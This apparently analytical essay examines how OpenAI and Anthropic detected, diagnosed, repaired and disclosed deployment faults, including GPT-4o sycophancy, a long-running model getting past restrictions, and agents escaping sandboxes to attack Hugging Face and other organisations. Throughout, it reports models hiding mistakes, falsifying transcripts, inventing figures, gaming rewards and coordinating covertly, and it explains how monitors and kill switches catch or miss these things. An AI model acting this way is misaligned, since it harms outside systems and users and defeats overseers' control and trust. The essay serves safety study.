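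OpenAI has published fairly full accounts of three cases. Between 2020 and 2022, customers misused GPT-3 in ways the company had not prepared for. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter its users. In 2026, a model built to work unattended for long periods overstepped its instructions while OpenAI staff were trying it out. In all three cases, OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened inside the company.

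### Exposure

A fault may appear only under unusual conditions, so who uses a system can matter more than how many people do. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers, it had prepared mainly for dangers that researchers had already studied, especially propaganda. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI later stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes. These included promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

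OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. A developer can predict before releasing a model that spammers will want it. OpenAI's customers mainly showed it which abuses were frequent enough to deserve most of its attention.

The long-running model met conditions that tests designed for shorter tasks had left out. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a barrier and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, and it had many chances to overstep during a job lasting many hours. OpenAI describes an internal evaluation in which the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task taken from a public contest. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post theirs publicly. The model got past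 a barrier that should have stopped it and posted its results publicly.

Nobody had designed that conflict between two sets of instructions; it arose from the task itself. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* treats the case as a problem in verification and validation (how engineers check that a system does what it should). It places the failure among situations that the company's tests had sampled too thinly.

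Internal use can also miss problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff mostly use models for the work of AI researchers, so the findings may not hold elsewhere. It also notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company learns less about what the model would have done without the safeguard.

### Detection

The *detection probability* of a fault, *d*, is the chance that somebody notices one occurrence of it and reports it to people who can act. If occurrences are independent, the fault will happen 1/*d* times on average by the time the first report arrives. When *d* is one in 1,000, a service where the fault happens 100 times a day will take about ten days to reach those 1,000 occurrences, and a service where it happens once a day will take nearly three years. The first report comes much sooner at the busier service, but about as many people have run into the fault by then.

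The fault then goes on happening while the developer works on a repair. If it happens *r* times a day and the repair takes *T* days, the average total is

1/*d* + *rT*

If a fault occurs 1,000 times before someone reports it, and then 100 times a day during a three-day repair, it occurs 1,300 times in total. Better monitoring would reduce the 1,000, and a faster repair or fewer users would reduce the 300 that occur during the repair. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the repair starts after one report, which is seldom enough to persuade a company that anything is wrong.

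What a developer notices depends on what it is looking for. OpenAI had set up its guidelines and detection systems for GPT-3 to catch misleading political content and malware, and it says it took longer to deal with some misuse that its policies did not clearly cover. Its figure of "hundreds" also includes only the people it caught.

Good ratings concealed the fault in GPT-4o. Before releasing the new version, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them. The users seemed to like it. But flattery can earn good ratings, so they may well have encountered the fault during the test and rated the new version higher because of it.

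OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the other warnings the company had or lacked. The results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good. None of its release tests measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to follow users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

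The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder to test ChatGPT, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and received them. Somebody who really had the disorder might have welcomed the reply and so had no reason to report it.

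Developers can also search their records without waiting for complaints. OpenAI has had models search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened and check whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as ordinary ones to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. This helps developers decide where to look, but if one in 1,000 ordinary conversations contained a violation, only about two in 1,000 of these would. The method also seems poor at finding sycophancy, because flattery tends to improve people's mood.

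The long-running model told its user openly that it was working around a restriction, an advantage OpenAI may not have with later models. Detection that relies on such openness will fail if a model hides what it is doing. Mowshowitz observed that models were mostly escaping their restricted environments to report that they had finished a task, so people found out. He noted that people might never learn of an escape made for some other reason.

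### Diagnosis

To find the cause of a fault, a developer needs good records and some way to test its explanations. In its explanation of the GPT-4o fault, OpenAI says that when it trains such updates, the model writes replies to a prompt, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

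OpenAI believes that this change, together with others involving the model's memory of past chats and the use of fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI published this early assessment within a week of the rollback and said only that each change may have contributed.

Faults caused by a combination of changes are hard to anticipate because the number of combinations grows quickly. If a developer can include or leave out each of ten changes, it has 1,024 possible versions of the model. Testing the changes one at a time covers ten of those versions. OpenAI evaluates the combined model before release, but in this case its tests did not measure what had gone wrong.

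The diagnosis of the long-running model is more open to dispute. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. Forgetting could explain why a model gradually drifts from what the user asked, but it does not easily explain why a model would mention a restriction while working around it, as one did in an episode OpenAI describes.

Mowshowitz argues that the model puts finishing the task ahead of the limits on how it may do so, even when it has every reason to know the user would object. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* is closer to OpenAI's view. It argues that many failures to follow instructions or stay within a task's scope are ordinary system failures, which engineers can find by testing more of the possible situations. But it grants that wider testing does not solve the problem of a model that deliberately works out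 how to defeat the tests.

Repeating the restriction shortly before the model reaches a barrier could help separate these explanations. The reminder should stop most of the bad behaviour if forgetting is the cause, but make much less difference if the model gives too much weight to finishing the task. OpenAI does not report such a test in its account.

Similar behaviour can also have different causes. OpenAI describes an agent that switched off security alerts because it took its user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover the alerts too. An observer who saw only the disabled alerts might have concluded that the agent was trying to avoid oversight. A misread instruction could need a quite different repair from resistance to monitoring.

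### Repair

Developers can often make the fastest repair without diagnosing the fault. Late one Sunday in April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Even with full control of the model, OpenAI needed around two days to withdraw the faulty version after recognising the problem.

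Rolling back a faulty version does not undo what it has already done. When the long-running model posted its contest results, OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but contest participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure did little harm because the method was a better way to train a small model.

OpenAI stopped internal access to the long-running model while it worked on a more lasting repair. Earlier safeguards had judged actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to a result the user would never approve, so the new monitor examines the whole sequence. It can pause the model and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

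OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks. It reports that the resulting model stayed aligned for longer, but does not say by how much.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the problem candidly, but he objected to treating the repair as a solution. Using deployment to find the underlying problem can work, he wrote, but a developer that patches "the marginal issue over and over" is sitting on a time bomb. If a model suddenly finds several surprising ways out of a restricted environment, closing those routes does not remove its tendency to look for others, and a more capable successor will be better at finding them. He expected better memory for instructions to make incidents less frequent, which is useful but could also make the remaining tendency harder to see.

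The objection to the monitoring is fair, because monitoring contains bad behaviour without changing why the model behaves badly. The objection to the training is less clearly fair, because if forgetting caused many of the failures, training the model to remember addresses a cause. It also makes sense to install a monitor before anyone has settled the diagnosis, because the model may do harm in the meantime. Mowshowitz accepts monitoring as one layer of defence but rejects it as a medium- or long-term answer. In August 2026, when OpenAI was taking further expensive measures, he again argued that a company that sees this as a practical engineering problem is unlikely to solve the problems that come next.

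A fall in kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not specifically trained against would support its approach, while a fall only in the incidents it had already seen would support Mowshowitz's view.

Some repairs reach later systems. OpenAI did not filter toxic material out of GPT-3's training data as aggressively as it could have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. After seeing how customers misused GPT-3, it built programs to recognise sexual, hateful and violent text, among other things, and it reports also using them to filter training data. This is some evidence that lessons carry over from one model to the next, at least when the fault is as easy to recognise in the next model as toxic text is.

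### Checking the repair

A sensible repair can still do little. OpenAI had limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then piloted longer outputs with a small number of customers and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger. Without the pilot, it could have gone on counting the limits as a protection.

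Developers can make such checks routine by turning an incident into a test. They recreate the situation in which the model went wrong, define what counts as a repeat of the failure, and run each new version through the test many times. OpenAI did this with the failures of its long-running model, and says that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It gives no figures, but the claim is important because a better test score is of little use if behaviour in real use stays the same.

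A test built from an incident mainly shows how the model handles that incident. If engineers train the model on situations close to the test, it may learn to behave well only in those situations. They can guard against this by building tests from some incidents and holding others back until the repair is finished. If the model improves as much on the held-back incidents as on the others, the repair probably works more generally.

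OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. (Deployment Simulation replays past conversations for a different purpose, to forecast how an unreleased model will behave.) The safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. This was good evidence that the safeguards had improved, but because the model still attempted misaligned actions during the replays, it did not show that the model could do without them.

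The replays did not always reproduce the misbehaviour, partly because a model's choices vary at random and partly because OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the original conditions. A single clean replay is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked. If an unrepaired model misbehaves in half of all replays, it has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one replay, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten in a row.

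One action that OpenAI rated as low severity was a command that would have tried to stop every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran. The rating may be reasonable, since the damage would have stayed on one machine, but this was a near miss that the safeguards did nothing to prevent. A developer that rates such events only by what happened will underestimate its remaining problems.

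OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This finding applies only to that use of that model. In the same month, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

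#### What the GPT-4o rollback did not repair

OpenAI removed the sudden increase in flattery by restoring the earlier GPT-4o. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the ratings looked good. OpenAI wrote that one of the biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

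Later events suggest that the earlier version may also have been dangerous for some of those people. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. The boy had died on 11 April, two weeks before the update that OpenAI rolled back, so that update cannot have contributed to his death.

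In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indications of possible suicidal planning. With around 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been unwell without ChatGPT, so these figures do not measure the harm it caused. But they show how many vulnerable people can encounter a fault like flattery, which most users find only irritating. OpenAI therefore could not judge the repair by whether complaints about flattery had stopped.

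### Telling others

Developers train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one company's model may soon appear in another's. The public also needs to know about faults to judge how well a developer handles them. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation of the rollback "relatively thin" but compared the second, longer one to a good engineering report on a service outage. Only the second explains the reward signals and the decision to overrule testers, which are the parts another developer could use.

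In September 2026 OpenAI made a more general commitment when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), one model used an exposed access key without permission while looking up a county's earnings figures, then invented the figures when it still could not find them. Another uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file in its answer. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes from the user. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October.

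Any OpenAI employee can now flag unexpected model behaviour for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no deadline, so some of the most serious incidents are likely to take the longest to publish.

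The targets would still be a large improvement. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says the access-key and file-upload cases were discovered on 25 May, almost four months before publication. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", often because it waited until it had several cases to report together.

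The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI also acknowledged several incidents only after other people had reported them. In one, its agents took over a German-language wiki about programming, where researchers documented more than 15,000 edits going back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it resembled others it had already shared.

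That reason makes sense only if reports are meant solely to describe new kinds of fault. A known fault that recurs is also evidence about its repair, which may have failed or may never have reached the system involved. OpenAI's framework gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge existing assumptions. A repeat could easily fall outside these priorities. OpenAI says its reports should not be taken as evidence of how often misalignment occurs, so readers cannot use them to tell whether its repairs are working.

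Comparing companies by their published incidents is also unreliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled from public documents, took 21 incidents from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference mostly reflects how much each company had written down. According to the catalogue, companies may have missed or withheld far more severe incidents.

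#### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Governments have begun to require some reports. The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include incidents that lead to a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code covers security breaches and serious harm, and that it is unclear whether a wiki full of AI agents counts as either.

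These duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act also regulates *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers and police forces use to make decisions about people. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that an amending law has postponed the obligations on most of these systems until December 2027, and on those that serve as safety components in regulated products until August 2028.

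By November 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The last question is the most useful for judging whether a company learns from use. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, which urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare.

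#### Reporting under California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

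The law counts an event as an incident if someone dies or is injured because a developer lost control of a model or an intruder gained access to its weights. It also counts harm caused by a *catastrophic risk*, a term it uses only for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. An event that causes no harm qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

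Most near misses fall outside this definition. The GPT-4o update would almost certainly not have qualified had the law existed then. It is debatable whether the long-running model deceived OpenAI, since it evaded a control but told its user so. For that incident to qualify, OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the risk of catastrophe had grown. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider even the Hugging Face break-in serious enough to meet the threshold.

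In August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They want California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

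California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, which may encourage developers to be frank but also keeps the details from other developers with the same fault. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined incidents. Aviation's confidential reporting system, by contrast, collects near misses as well as harm and circulates the lessons to people who can use them. Under SB 53, an engineer at another AI company who wanted to know how a fault arose and whether the repair had worked would still have to rely on what the developer chose to publish.

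## Releasing in stages to limit harm while learning

At each step of a staged release, the developer decides whether to widen access, pause or withdraw the system. Software companies often release ordinary updates this way, because a bad update that reaches every machine at once can bring them all down. OpenAI had such an outage in December 2024, when it added a new monitoring service across its computers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*, problems began four minutes later, and ChatGPT and other services were down or impaired for more than four hours. OpenAI promised to improve its phased rollouts.

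### The tools, and what publishing the weights removes

Most of the tools for limiting how far a fault spreads work only while the developer keeps the model's weights to itself.

| Tool | What the developer does | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Gives the model to its own staff first | Useful only before publication |
| Trusted users | Admits a few outside organisations that it has vetted | Useful only before publication |
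| Rate limits | Caps how much each customer can use the model in a given time | Lost |
| Gradual widening | Lets in more users step by step | Lost |
| Pause | Stops the model while it investigates a problem | Lost |
| Rollback | Withdraws a version and restores an earlier one | Lost for every copy already downloaded |

In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years to allow more safety testing. He explained that weights cannot be recalled once they are out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch story. Publishing the weights also weakens monitoring, because the developer no longer has records of what people ask the model and users can leave out any filters the developer would have run alongside it. A developer can still publish smaller models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or run a model as a service for some months before publishing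 it.

Rolling back a model is easiest before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was learning to game its rewards. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before this behavior began and changed the training tasks.

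### What a small stage can miss

Let *p* be the chance that one use of a system brings out a fault, and *d* the detection probability, as before. The chance that a single use leads to a report is then *pd*. If uses are independent, the chance of at least one report in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of a report, *n* has to be about 3/(*pd*). This is the rule of three again, with *pd* in place of *p*.

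Suppose a chatbot has a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations, and one occurrence in 100 leads to a report. The developer starts with 500 trusted users, who each have 20 conversations a day for 20 days. In those 200,000 conversations the fault appears about twice, and the chance that anyone reports it is only 2 per cent, so the developer will almost certainly receive no reports and move to the next stage. A 95 per cent chance of a report would require 30 million conversations. These users would take more than eight years to have that many, while a service with 10 million conversations a day would take three days.

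The larger service finds the fault much sooner, but the average number of occurrences up to the first report is still 1/*d*, or 100 here. That number doesn't depend on *p*, although a rarer fault takes longer to reach it.

The scale of a release matters more after a fault is reported, while the fault continues to occur. The next table assumes that the developer takes two days to respond, about as long as OpenAI took to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o.

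| Conversations a day | Occurrences a day | Average wait for a report | Occurrences by then | Occurrences during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 days | 100 | 0.2 | about 100 |
| 10 million | 100 | 1 day | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 2.4 hours | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |

The first row is unrealistic because no company would run a trial for 1,000 days. After 20 days, the developer would release the chatbot more widely with the fault still in it. If the developer went straight to 100 million conversations a day, it could expect about 2,100 occurrences of the fault. If it first spent three days at 10 million a day, it could expect about 300 occurrences at that stage and would have a 95 per cent chance of getting a report. Intermediate steps are therefore worth having even when the first trial went well.

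A small stage is much more useful if the developer watches it closely. With only 10,000 conversations a day, the developer can review a large share of them and urge users to report anything odd. If that raises *d* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the chance of catching the fault during the 20-day trial rises from 2 to 63 per cent, and the average number of occurrences up to the first report falls from 100 to two. Unless the fault is common, a company that limits access without watching more closely gains little from the trial except delay.

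The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same from one stage to the next. Vetted hospital staff are unlikely to use a chatbot to write scams, so a trial with them could last for years without revealing how well the chatbot resists scammers.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in *sandboxes*, computing environments isolated from other systems. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

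OpenAI relies on different protections at different stages. Early on, it cannot count on the model's alignment, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. But an isolated agent is of limited use to employees. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, OpenAI's code and its internal infrastructure, and that the company then depends more on alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. Engineers can test a barrier by attacking it, but it is harder to find out whether a model will behave well, especially if it can recognise their tests.

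Reviews between stages are useful only if they sometimes end in a refusal, and OpenAI's have. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly showed more deception than its predecessors in internal testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. It also paused internal access to its long-running model after staff had begun to use it. But the reviewers belong to the organisation that wants to release the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

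### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic divides access by type of user as well as by time. It first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to a small group of organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. TechSpot reports that these users found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) says that Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in June 2026, and released a model of the same class to the public days later.

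Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. In Fable, *classifiers* (programs that sort requests by type) passed requests on dangerous topics, such as cyberattacks, to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that the classifiers were set cautiously and would catch some harmless requests. The arrangement depends on Anthropic running the model itself, because anyone who had the weights could run Mythos.

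Anthropic kept the division in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust.

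Use provides much better evidence about the first of those claims than about the second. Anthropic can count blocked requests, and a biologist whose harmless question gets a weaker answer has a reason to complain, but an attacker who gets past the classifiers won't report it. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic keeps records of Fable and Mythos use for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of attack. Customers in regulated industries could refuse such storage with earlier models but cannot with these.

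Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it well. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organisations have it, whereas a general release lets all defenders check their own systems. He also thought Anthropic released Fable partly to be first on the market. His argument is strongest where the classifiers allow defensive work and stop attacks, but attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws.

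### The Hugging Face incident

Developers stage releases to confine early harm to a small group of users, but this fails if a system can reach people outside the group. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

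The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The test they investigated required agents to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone.

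Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared system. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part.

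METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the hidden codes but believed the scoring program would check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how the scoring works.

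METR acknowledges that the investigation had limits. It had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine, and it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. A developer that relies on such records to find faults cannot assume they are complete or accurate.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not learn how significant this was. Engineers rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Under the formula, the May sighting did not count as detection, because the people who could have stopped the tests did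 not learn what it meant.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, which made the delay worse, and it was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on these evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful work, on its latest models intended for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the pause lasted two weeks, while the company strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions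 from other agents.

Monitoring became compulsory for training and tests in which models at or above a set level of capability use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of one of the most serious alerts that nothing is wrong, they are expected to pause the work, so the default is to stop when the evidence is unclear. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

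In October, OpenAI reported that it had replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring system. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, which Business Today notes was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran this test itself and that nobody has published an independent check of it.

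The replay is good evidence that the new system can catch a repeat of the same attack. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because OpenAI had studied this one closely and used hindsight to make a monitor better at spotting the behaviour involved. To look for faults that its first layer of monitoring misses, OpenAI sends a second layer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the first does not flag. If the first layer never flags a fault, *d* is at most 0.05 even if the second layer always recognises it, so the fault will occur at least 20 times on average before anyone notices.

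A replay also cannot show whether people would act on the alert. OpenAI learned this in September, when a model in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

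In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the software running the model must get approval from Control Room before it produces output, so Control Room can stop a job even if the research program does not follow the instruction. If Control Room fails, every request fails too. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to stop the job, and much of the delay in September may have come before that decision.

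### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic reported on 30 July that models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

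All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and had a live connection. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records.

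The first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including one. The rate is only a rough guide because the faulty runs all came from one company's tests. Limited review was a bigger obstacle than the number of runs. Anthropic had already run the tests, but it usually reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, so it was unlikely to find the faulty runs until it looked for them.

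Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task, and had been reckless about harm. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions without the configuration error, in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

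Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules. A monitor now blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers have to check that the sandbox is sealed and ask the model to try to break out under supervision. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for another route when there isn't one. Instructions must forbid the model to use the internet rather than state that it has no access, because if that statement is false, the model has a reason to think that the real systems it finds are imitations.

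Anthropic also ran its new monitors on the old transcripts. The blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident, which had worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated those statements as true, which shows that two safeguards can fail together when both depend on the model's own account.

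Later models did better in tests of this kind. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Its outputs also referred to a suspected test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

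## What aviation and medicine learned from use

A new airliner or medicine goes through years of testing before a regulator approves it for public use. Both industries also have organised ways of learning from what goes wrong afterwards, which they have needed because serious faults have got past even careful testing.

### How a test misled the Comet's designers

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on 2 May 1952. It flew at more than 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and the pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air was about 50 per cent greater than usual. The cabin stretched slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent. Repeated loading can crack metal at stresses far too low to break it in a single loading, which engineers call *fatigue*.

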